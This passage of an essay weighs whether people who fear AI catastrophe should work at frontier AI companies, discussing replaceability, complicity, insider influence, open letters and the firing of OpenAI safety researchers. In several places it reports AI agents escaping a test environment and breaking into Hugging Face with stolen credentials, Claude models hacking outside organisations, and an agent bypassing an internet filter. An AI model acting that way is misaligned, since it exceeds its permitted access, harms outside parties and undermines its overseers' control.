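Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for these decisions. His deeper complaint is that the company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more charitably it thinks of them, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration. He says he felt this himself and didn't fully appreciate it until he left. An Anthropic employee who thinks too badly of OpenAI overestimates r_u, and therefore the value of competing, and underestimates p. In the two-developer example, if the true chance that a rival holds back is 20% and she puts it at 5%, she will favour racing when she should favour restraint.

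A person who has quit may also find it comfortable to believe that his old employer does harm, and Zarkesh formed much of his current view by talking with people outside Anthropic, including employees of its competitors. Still, while he calls OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch", he acknowledges that OpenAI may prefer limits based on perplexity because they suit its competitive position. He doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good. He also thinks the case for its existence no longer needs to rest on a low opinion of its competitors.

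Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from the frontier, but he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic might keep a good part of its influence while running second and adding less to the race. A pessimist on its staff could consistently believe that the company should exist and argue at work that it should let someone else go first.

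## Whether a good job can exist inside a harmful company

Anthropic may have done more harm by speeding up the AI race than good through its caution. Carlsmith doubts this, but he thinks his own job there could be worth doing even if it has. He knows people concerned about AI safety who work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

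He also gives the main reason to distrust this fallback, which is that a new employee should expect, to a first approximation, to be "an additional multiplier/strengthener of whatever vector that institution represents". Most jobs exist because they help a company do more of what it already does. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the ordinary business of a company with 5,000 employees raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 per million. The average employee's share is 2 per million. If a safety researcher's presence helps the business as much as an average colleague's does, her research has to lower the risk by more than 2 per million for her job to reduce the risk overall.

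Even a job with good effects might be wrong to take, and a choice that is fine for one person might go badly if many people made it. So the fallback raises three separate questions:

- Does this role lower the risk, compared with what would happen if she turned it down?
- Is it permissible to take the role, given what the company is doing?
- Would it be good if everyone who reasons this way did the same?

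Carlsmith doesn't try to settle all this. He relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly as well as doing good. An intuition about one's friends is weak evidence, but he uses it only to support a modest claim. If the intuition is right, the fact that a company is harmful isn't enough by itself to prove that nobody should work there.

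### What happens to the job if she refuses

The philosopher William MacAskill gave the standard account of replaceability. If a doctor at a charity saves ten lives a week, but her replacement would have saved nine, then by taking the job she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company adds nothing to carbon emissions if her replacement would have caused just as many. He concludes that taking a lucrative but "morally controversial" job and donating the money can be better than taking a blameless job that pays less. He doesn't extend this to "reprehensible" jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

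The subtraction is too simple, because the replacement has to come from somewhere. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, calls this the "Iteration Effect": each replacement leaves a gap that somebody else fills, and so on down a chain. Say an excellent engineer would raise the risk by 5 per million in a pretraining job and the runner-up would raise it by 4. She seems to add only 1. But if she refuses, the runner-up leaves a similar job at a rival. The rival hires someone who raises the risk by 3, and that person's old job goes to a newcomer from banking, who raises it by 2. The totals for the three jobs are

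if she accepts: 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 per million

if she refuses: 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 per million.

Her decision therefore adds 3 per million, because its net effect is to put her in the industry instead of the banker. If nobody had filled the last job, her decision would have added the full 5 per million.

80,000 Hours, which had promoted the replaceability argument, partly retreated from it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that someone with a good personal fit for a job probably isn't very replaceable. If so, a gifted safety researcher probably does more good than the replaceability argument implies, and a gifted pretraining engineer probably does more harm. It is also a reason to be suspicious when someone claims that anyone could have done the harmful part of her job but only she could have done the useful part. Both claims can be true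 if engineers are plentiful and people who know how to test for scheming are rare, but she should have to argue for that.

MacAskill was writing about giving, so his argument applies only partly to safety researchers. The philanthropist he describes does good outside the company, with money she can redirect whenever she finds a better cause, while a safety researcher does good through work inside the company, and her employer decides what happens to that work.

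### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Bernard Williams thought that even the most careful calculation of effects leaves something out. His 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" describes George, a chemist with a new PhD, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague argues that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would otherwise go to a keener man who would push the research harder.

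A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much they improve people's lives overall, will tell George to accept and will think the answer obvious. Williams objects that this leaves no room for the idea that each person is specially responsible for his own acts, which he links to integrity. He doesn't claim that refusing would have better effects, and he accepts that effects can sometimes outweigh this responsibility. In a companion case, a captain will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim agrees to shoot one of them. As MacAskill notes, Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but objects to treating the question as easy.

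George's case therefore supports the modest claim that a pessimist can have a real reason to refuse a job even if her refusal makes the world slightly more dangerous. The strength of that reason depends on the job. George can do good only by being less zealous than his rival, so he would spend his career half-heartedly doing work he thinks nobody should do. A researcher who tests models for danger does good by doing her job well, and her daily work expresses her convictions. A pessimist in pretraining is much more like George, except that she is better paid and has more alternatives.

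MacAskill replies to Williams with the example of a climate campaigner who hates the idea of working for a petrochemical company. He argues that if she hates it only because such work usually harms the climate, and her work there would help, then her aversion rests on a mistake and integrity requires her to revise it. His model is Friedrich Engels, who funded Marx's research by working at a capitalist firm he loathed. The reply succeeds against a pessimistic researcher whose deepest commitment is to lower the risk of AI catastrophe. But another researcher's deepest commitment may be never to help build something that could kill people who didn't agree to it. Her aversion doesn't rest on a factual mistake, so the reply doesn't apply to her.

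It also matters who bears the harm. A trader who speculates in wheat changes which poor people lose out, so even if she does less damage overall than her replacement would, some of them can complain that they would have been fine without her. Carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, so a job that lowers total emissions leaves nobody worse off. Extinction risk is more like carbon, because a job that lowers the chance of everyone dying lowers it for each person alive, including those who would object to the company. MacAskill accepts that it seems wrong to cause the deaths of 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others, but with extinction risk the harm and the larger benefit fall on the same people. The comparison with carbon fits narrower dangers less well. If criminals use the company's model to attack a hospital, the patients harmed may gain nothing from the researcher's work.

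### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote about complicity with humanitarian work in mind, where feeding starving people may mean supplying a warlord. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame depend on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, puts this as

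blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A pessimist doesn't want a catastrophe, so the second term is zero for her, but the first can still be large. Responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that the thing is wrong. This has an awkward consequence for stayers. Suppose two engineers write the same code, one of whom expects a catastrophe and one of whom thinks the idea is science fiction. If her responsibility is 1 and his is 0.5, she bears twice the blame. (He doesn't escape altogether, because Lepora and Goodin also count what a person could and should have known.)

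Being replaceable reduces an employee's blame but doesn't remove it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a contribution is essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any nearby possible world. Hardly any employee's work is essential to a frontier model, but it can still contribute to the wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are worse than complicit. They are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility for it, according to Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book (2017). The getaway driver in a bank robbery is a co-principal. If building a dangerous model is wrong, the people who train it look more like the driver than like the dealer who sold him the car.

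Lepora and Goodin still think that complicity can be the right choice when it is the lesser evil. They ask only that you keep calling it an evil rather than "deny that you are doing anything wrong at all". A researcher who stays could accept that she is contributing to something wrong because the alternative is worse. That description fits Carlsmith's bleak account of his employer better than a claim that she is doing nothing wrong.

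This account of complicity is hard to apply to AI because it requires a wrong to be complicit in. A warlord's reign of terror is plainly wrong, but whether a careful developer does wrong by building frontier models depends largely on whether competition from rivals justifies building them. If it does, the developer's staff aren't complicit in anything. Even if it doesn't, the formula gives no way to judge how bad it is to impose a 10% chance of catastrophe, as opposed to causing one.

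### Rotblat and the missing rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, helped design the atomic bomb but left the project before it was finished. He started the work because he thought that if Hitler could get the bomb, the only protection was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. His aim in building it was to prevent anyone from using it. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says this argument enabled him to "still my conscience".

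Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944 and soon saw that building the bomb took such an enormous effort that Germany was unlikely to manage it. In March, as he recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), General Leslie Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He nevertheless kept working for most of the year because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

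Rotblat later described why colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought these people, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

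Rotblat's story is good evidence that a justification based on a rival can persist after the rival is gone. Even he, who took the justification more seriously than most, kept working for months in case the Germans found a shortcut, and many of his colleagues found new reasons to stay. His departure is not evidence that leaving makes the world safer, since the Americans still tested the bomb the following July. He left because his own reason for taking part was gone, which is closer to Williams's thinking than to a calculation of effects.

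AI researchers are unlikely to get as clear a signal as Rotblat did. He feared one enemy project, and intelligence could establish that it had stopped. A frontier developer has several rivals, and they keep releasing models. Rotblat also had no equivalent of a safety role. His work helped build a weapon, so quitting was the obvious response once he no longer wanted it built. A researcher who works on making AI less likely to kill people may have more reason to stay as her opinion of the project worsens.

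### Evaluation, character and pretraining

Nobody at a frontier developer can assume that her work doesn't speed it up. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2023), a career review for 80,000 Hours, says that the vast majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI progress, including many outside research and engineering. It treats alignment research and some other roles differently. The review says that working at a frontier company may be the best option for some people, but that some of the roles may be "extremely harmful".

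The fallback is meant for the case where the company is worse than the employee thinks, so we can test it by assuming a worse company. The table gives invented figures for three roles, in chances per million, then doubles and triples the harm from speeding the company up.

| Role | Lowers risk by | Raises risk by | Net reduction | If the harm is double | If the harm is triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
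| Evaluating models for danger | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Shaping a model's character | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Pretraining | 0.5 | 5 | −4.5 | −9.5 | −14.5 |

Evaluation is the safest of the three because most of its value doesn't depend on thinking well of the company. It does depend on the company listening. Imagine that one model in twenty is too dangerous to release, that a good evaluator would catch it 60% of the time and her replacement 40%, and that the company acts on half of such findings. She then prevents

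0.05 × (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.5 = 0.005,

or one dangerous release for every 200 models. If the company never acts on bad results, she prevents none, and her report mainly helps it to release models with a clear conscience. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, claims that the vast majority of safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". Her place in the process would then count against her, because Lepora and Goodin give more weight to contributions close to the wrong, and hers is among the last before release. Outside evaluators with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do much of the same work without joining the company, which makes the job itself less necessary.

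Work on a model's character is more mixed than evaluation, whose findings can stop a release, because a better character helps to sell the product. Carlsmith can't easily separate the part of his work that makes Claude safer from the part that makes it more pleasant to use. If the company turned out to be harmful, he would have been improving the product that does the harm. His fallback argument still has some force, because if a company is going to release a powerful model anyway, it is better for the model to have good values. But the argument depends on specs mattering for catastrophic risk, and he is unsure whether they do.

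The argument that a good job can exist inside a harmful company gives almost no support to a pessimist who works on pretraining. She needs it only if the company is harmful, and in that case her job is to strengthen the harmful part. Being replaceable would reduce the harm she does, but it wouldn't make the job good. She could donate her salary, but she would then be relying on MacAskill's argument, and the donations would have to outweigh the damage. Another of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately kept the factories inefficient. An engineer who copied him would have to deceive her colleagues every day. She could still do good by arguing for caution at work, but she would then be justifying the job by her influence, and would have to show that pretraining gives her more of it than a job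 that doesn't make models stronger.

### If everyone reasoned this way

A rule of taking good roles at doubtful companies can fail even if everyone who follows it describes her role accurately. Suppose the first hundred safety researchers at a company each lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 in a million, and the next hundred lower it by only 3 each, because the first group has taken the best projects. Each researcher also raises the risk by 2 by helping the company, and could lower it by 4 by working elsewhere. The average researcher at the company lowers the risk by 6.5, or 4.5 after subtracting the harm, so someone who judges her prospects by that average will join rather than work elsewhere. But each of the second hundred lowers the risk by only 1 after subtracting the harm, and should have gone elsewhere.

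Carlsmith worries about so much of the field's safety talent gathering at Anthropic. The risks he lists include groupthink, less willingness to criticise the company, and too much dependence on one organisation. He thinks Anthropic is a notably better place for him to do his particular work, but accepts that by working there he adds to the problem.

Williams considered whether George might set a bad example and dismissed the idea because George was "not in a sufficiently public situation", but Carlsmith's situation was very public. Williams also observed that when a good act sets a bad precedent, the imitators must have confused their situation with the original one. Carlsmith's readers could realistically make this mistake. An engineer could read his careful defence of work on Claude's spec, remember that thoughtful people go to Anthropic, and accept a job in pretraining, which the defence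 hardly covers.

### Consent

Carlsmith objects to any private company having the power to "impose this kind of risk on every living human", and he supports attempts to prevent it. Ideally, he thinks, no single government or multilateral project would have that power either, though he is less sure that this is feasible. He took a job at a company that he thinks is trying to build the technology that poses this risk.

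A critic can grant that a researcher's work lowers the risk and still object to it. If imposing the risk is wrong because nobody agreed to it, then imposing a slightly smaller risk is wrong for the same reason. Similarly, a nurse who helps a surgeon operate on a patient who never consented may make the patient safer. But she is still taking part in an operation that she believes the surgeon had no right to begin, and accepting wages for it.

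The nurse answers that the surgeon won't stop if she walks out, and that the patient would want her to stay. She can support a rule against such operations and still stay with patients until there is one. Similarly, Carlsmith can believe that no company should have this power and still try to make its use less dangerous until someone takes it away. MacAskill suggests asking the people affected what they would want. Since a job that lowers the risk of extinction lowers it for everyone, it's hard to see why any of them would object to the job itself.

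I think this answer succeeds for a role that really lowers the risk, but imagined agreement is weaker than actual agreement. Jim's captives understand their situation and beg him to accept the captain's offer. Nobody has asked eight billion people about AI safety jobs, and a researcher who is wrong about whether her work helps would be relying on permission they wouldn't give. A pretraining engineer is in a worse position, because she would have to tell people that she is raising their risk of death, though perhaps not by much more than someone else in her job would.

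Shaping a model's character also raises a problem of consent, because people could welcome a lower risk and still object to a few employees choosing the values of a powerful agent that everyone will have to live with. Carlsmith shares this worry "about who has what sort of say in those decisions". His presence at Anthropic might improve the decisions, but they would still be private.

The nurse's answer also commits her to helping end such operations. After Carlsmith published his post, a reader asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. He replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition and might still sign, but wanted to work out what sort of public support it made sense to require. According to the same reader, several employees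 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, even though the ban would apply to their employers.

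## The claim that insiders can learn, influence decisions and warn the public

A researcher who doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time has little reason to join a frontier developer for the research itself. She might still hope to learn how these companies work, push her employer towards caution, or tell outsiders what she knows. These benefits don't depend on each other. An engineer with no say in company decisions, for example, can still learn a great deal and sign a public letter.

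Some people who want a halt to frontier development argue that researchers who expect catastrophe should push for it from outside the companies, because the companies have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith doubts that outsiders are generally better placed to bring about restraint, because much of the good he hopes developers will do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, would promote restraint.

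### Who gains from what an insider learns

When Carlsmith announced his move, he had nearly finished a series of essays on how to solve alignment, which he admitted operated "at a fairly high level of abstraction". He wanted to find out what it would take to put his ideas into practice and what they were missing, and to work with the people most likely to implement them. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay.

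This is a good reason for him, but whether it's good for anyone else depends on where the knowledge goes. If he uses it to improve Claude's spec, the benefit is already part of *s*, the amount by which his work lowers the risk, so he shouldn't count it again. If he shares it with colleagues, Anthropic benefits and may then build faster. Regulators and outside researchers gain only what he can publish or take to his next job without revealing confidential information.

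Some inside knowledge does reach the public. In July 2026 Nicholas Joseph, the head of pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in a public comment that models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier but now only gave Claude high-level instructions. Outsiders couldn't have observed either change directly, and both bear on how close AI systems are to improving themselves. But these accounts are general impressions, and a government that wanted to know how much faster research had become would need measurements. The companies mostly decide which measurements to release.

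Outside investigators have given the public more detailed knowledge. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, access to its offices for six days. METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for the investigation. His understanding of the systems helped independent experts explain a serious failure to the public, which is a strong example of how inside knowledge can be useful. He could help only because OpenAI had decided to let the investigators in.

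Other observations become public only when the observer leaves. Zvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said in his resignation essay that in three and a half years there he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. This information is not a trade secret, and it would have been useful to know earlier.

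### Which decisions an employee can change

Carlsmith hopes that the company will take good actions, including switching to automated alignment research at the right moment. An employee can take credit only for making those actions more likely.

Even a slightly higher chance that a developer supports a good safety law could matter a lot. Suppose Anthropic's support for such a law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 500 in a million (an invented figure). An employee who raises the chance of that support from 50% to 51% would then lower the risk by 5 in a million, about as much as the safety researchers in the earlier examples do through their research.

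A worried employee can influence a decision only if the outcome is in doubt. If a safety measure would barely hurt the company, it will probably adopt the measure without her. If the measure would cripple the company, a few worried employees are unlikely to change the decision, and Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do good when that would hurt it so badly. Her influence should therefore be greatest over measures that would do the company real but tolerable harm.

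Anthropic's recent record roughly fits this pattern. In his reply to Calvin, which Zvi printed in full, Amodei lists other things the company did to its own disadvantage besides delaying its Mythos-class models. It backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. Its safeguards against biological weapons block so many legitimate requests that competitors advertise their own looser ones. In June 2026 he also argued that the government should have the power to block the release of models. None of this required Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier.

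Critics think even this description is too generous. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes one critic's accusation that Anthropic tries to weaken or kill strong safety rules in the European Union, California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. Both descriptions could be partly true, because a company can support rules it finds acceptable and resist stricter ones. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he didn't know the details of its lobbying but would plausibly push harder for regulation than it did.

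The pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, which Calvin criticises Anthropic for abandoning, could have hurt the company much more. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause hurts a company most when rivals are close behind, so Anthropic gave up the promise for the situation in which it would have been hardest to keep.

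One of the pessimists inside Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky, may have been on the winning side of the argument. He works on the design of the policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, and he has said that in unclear cases he would judge a pause by what it could accomplish. Someone with that view could sincerely prefer a flexible policy to a fixed promise, but what he argued for in this case isn't public. An outsider who knows only that a company employs worried people can't tell what they argued for, or whether they agreed with each other.

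### Why the companies paused

The training pauses of August and September 2026 look like better evidence that insiders can slow a company down. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

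In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, from Press Trust of India, attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. An Associated Press report instead attributed it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

All of these pauses followed incidents that would have alarmed a company with no pessimists on its staff. When your software has broken into another firm's servers, your lawyers, your customers and the newspapers all give you reasons to stop and look. Suppose that a company whose worried staff have real influence would pause after such an incident 80% of the time, and that one whose staff have none would pause 60% of the time (both figures are invented). An observer who starts at 50% on whether the staff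 have influence, and then sees a pause, should move to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

A pause without any incident would be much more informative. If the influential staff would bring one about 10% of the time, and it would otherwise happen only 2% of the time, the observer should move to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02) ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

Minutes or memos from the decision would be even better evidence. They might show that researchers objected before anyone outside knew of a problem, and that executives first refused and then changed their minds. Comparing two companies that had similar incidents but different staff would also help. The nearest thing to such a comparison is Andrew Trask's count, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, of who had signed the July letter on pacing AI development by the evening of its release. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Trask found that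 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% of OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI seems to have paused more of its training. This suggests that the severity of the incidents mattered more than the number of worried staff, though two companies are a tiny sample, and a few senior people may have more influence than hundreds of signatories.

Staff may also have influenced smaller decisions. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei agrees that the company could have handled the matter better. Internal objections from researchers may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been responding to public criticism. Either way, its alignment specialists didn't stop the letter from going out.

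None of this shows that insiders lack influence, since most of their influence would be invisible from outside, particularly when it prevents something. But a researcher who takes a job mainly for the influence should be able to name a decision she expects to affect, and should check after a year or two whether she did. Otherwise she can use the argument to justify staying at any company indefinitely, by crediting every good decision to the worried staff and treating every bad one as a reason the company needs them.

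### The letter of July 2026

Public warnings are easier to assess because anyone can read them. The largest so far by people inside the industry is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, shortly after the news about Hugging Face. Its signatories noted that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

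A plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same total. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day, and this growth probably explains why later articles give different numbers. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Marks all signed.

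The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the letter "softpedaling". He wrote that its opening sentence, which says a good outcome "is not guaranteed", was a strange way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He added that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it.

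Zvi would also have liked stronger language, but he thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. They disagree about what a warning is for. A senator can learn more about how widespread concern is from a mild letter with a thousand signatures, but the public learns very little from it about how bad things might get.

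Seventy signatories added comments, which were sometimes much blunter than the letter and showed differences of opinion that it didn't. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. David Clyde, from OpenAI's pretraining team, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, though, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet and only wanted the option to slow down.

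The comments also show that capability staff can warn the public. Clyde and Joseph both work on pretraining, the job that is hardest to defend as useful research. Their warnings are valuable because they see the rate of progress first-hand. But they would still know what they had seen if they quit, so the value of one comment can hardly justify years of making models stronger.

The companies' support for the letter makes it poor evidence that staff can influence their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The staff may have persuaded the executives, or the executives may have welcomed a request to government that required nothing of their own companies in the meantime. The support probably did make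 the letter more effective as a warning, since nobody could dismiss it as the complaint of a few disgruntled employees.

Even with that support, 267 of the original signatories, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, and others may have worried about how their managers would react.

### The stricter statement

Employees had an earlier chance to sign the more demanding Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in 2025. It calls for the ban on superintelligence that a reader asked Carlsmith about, and it had over 50,000 signatories by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Carlsmith hadn't signed because he hadn't yet worked out how much public support to require before lifting the ban.

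Carlsmith did not sign the earlier statement, which would have stopped his employer building superintelligence, but he later signed the July letter, which his employer endorsed. There is no evidence that he was favoring his employer, though a cynic could suspect it, and his objection to the earlier statement was specific. Still, it was a fairly small objection for someone who puts the risk in double digits. Several people signed the July letter with reservations and explained them in a comment. One of them, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". Carlsmith could have signed the earlier statement and published a similar note about public support.

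Carlsmith gave a longer answer in March 2026 in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which argues that humanity should try hard to be able to slow AI development when safety requires it. He thinks that if a company's product could kill everyone, the law should forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the product meets clear safety standards, and that the company's case for safety should be at least as detailed as those regulators ask for in nuclear power or commercial flight. He says this is vastly more than AI companies currently have to do.

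He also worries that an international halt could concentrate power in too few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and he rejects the idea that the field should largely abandon technical safety work. These doubts help explain his hesitation over a blanket ban. When he signed the July letter, his only comment was a link to this essay.

### What employees may say

The March essay is a useful test of Carlsmith's freedom to speak, because in it he calls for laws that would bind Anthropic, his employer. He negotiated the terms for his public writing before he joined. He needs the company's approval to publish writing specifically about his work there, such as Claude's spec. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated on his plans for writing about AI.

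These terms are good by the standards of the industry's recent past. The Hill reported that in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

Carlsmith has used the freedom. His Substack lists two essays and two talks between December 2025 and April 2026. One of the talks, at Yale Law School, was about how to write constitutions for AI systems, which is close to his own job, so the arrangement doesn't stop him from speaking publicly about it.

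He expects some pressures to remain despite the agreement. Even without a formal rule, colleagues can discourage a person from speaking. Outsiders read an AI company employee's opinions differently and examine them more closely, which can make it tempting to say nothing. Some of what he knows is confidential, though he didn't expect this to affect his writing on the broader issues very much. He is also busy. If he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will consider that a strong reason to leave. He says he won't feel obliged to speak up every time Anthropic does something he disagrees with, so his silence on a subject is weak evidence of what he thinks of it.

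The terms protect his freedom to share opinions better than his freedom to share evidence. He could have written most of the March essay while still at Open Philanthropy. His job lets him see things that outsiders can't, but he needs Anthropic's permission to tell the public about them. The company may readily give permission, and it has a legitimate interest in keeping some things secret. But the agreement would help him least when it mattered most, if he wanted to warn people about something Anthropic preferred not to discuss.

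### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute over evidence can end with the researcher leaving the company, as Korbak's did. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with him and two colleagues on its safety team, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had signed the July letter.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking its intellectual property,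 which he denied doing. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI disputes their account. In a 9 October statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter described, and that they generally keep individual employment matters private. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

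Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a data rule while doing work that his managers also found inconvenient. But the effect on the people who remain doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If they can't tell which conversation with METR broke the rule, they will probably avoid some conversations that OpenAI permits, or even wants. The company could reduce that harm by publishing the rule and some examples of what it allows, without discussing the three individuals.

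The dismissals weaken the argument that insiders can learn and warn the public, at least at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni were following that argument by using their positions inside a developer to help independent experts understand it. The dismissals also bear on Christiano's reason for joining OpenAI's board, because the three researchers addressed their letter to, among others, the safety and security committee, where he now sits. This was an early opportunity for oversight from that position to change how the company behaves, if it can.

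### What her presence tells the public

An employee's presence may reassure the public too much while she waits for a chance to influence decisions or warn people. Carlsmith feared that his own would. He accepts that people can learn something from his choice, because he thinks better of Anthropic's attitude to safety than of some competitors' and so feels more comfortable working there. But he doesn't want people to infer more than that. He thinks he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, and he doesn't intend to defend the company's conduct.

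Publishing all this was the right thing to do, but a disclaimer corrects only the people who read it. Suppose that Carlsmith's real trust in Anthropic is 5 out of 10, and that people who hear only that he took the job assume it is 8 (these figures are invented). If a hundred people hear the news and ten of them read his post, their average estimate is

(90 × 8 + 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = 7.7.

The post has corrected only a tenth of the error. To correct the rest, his warning would need to reach about as many people as the news of his job did.

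Hubinger and Marks came much closer to that in September, when they publicly backed Coxon's warning. Lichtenberg reports that the warning had over 100 million views within days. It reached so many people because Coxon had resigned, and people who still worked there confirmed it, so the public didn't have to rely on one former employee's complaint.

The endorsement objection is therefore much stronger against a pessimist who shares her fears only inside the company than against one who states them publicly and often. Signing the July letter anonymously would have added one signature, but it wouldn't have corrected what anyone inferred from seeing her name on the staff list.

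## Pay, shares and colleagues as sources of bias

A safety researcher at a frontier developer may have a sound argument for taking her job and still have accepted that argument for a bad reason. The job pays very well, people she respects admire it, and accepting the argument lets her feel justified in taking it. If the same reasoning had led to a badly paid job that her friends looked down on, she might have examined it harder and found a flaw.

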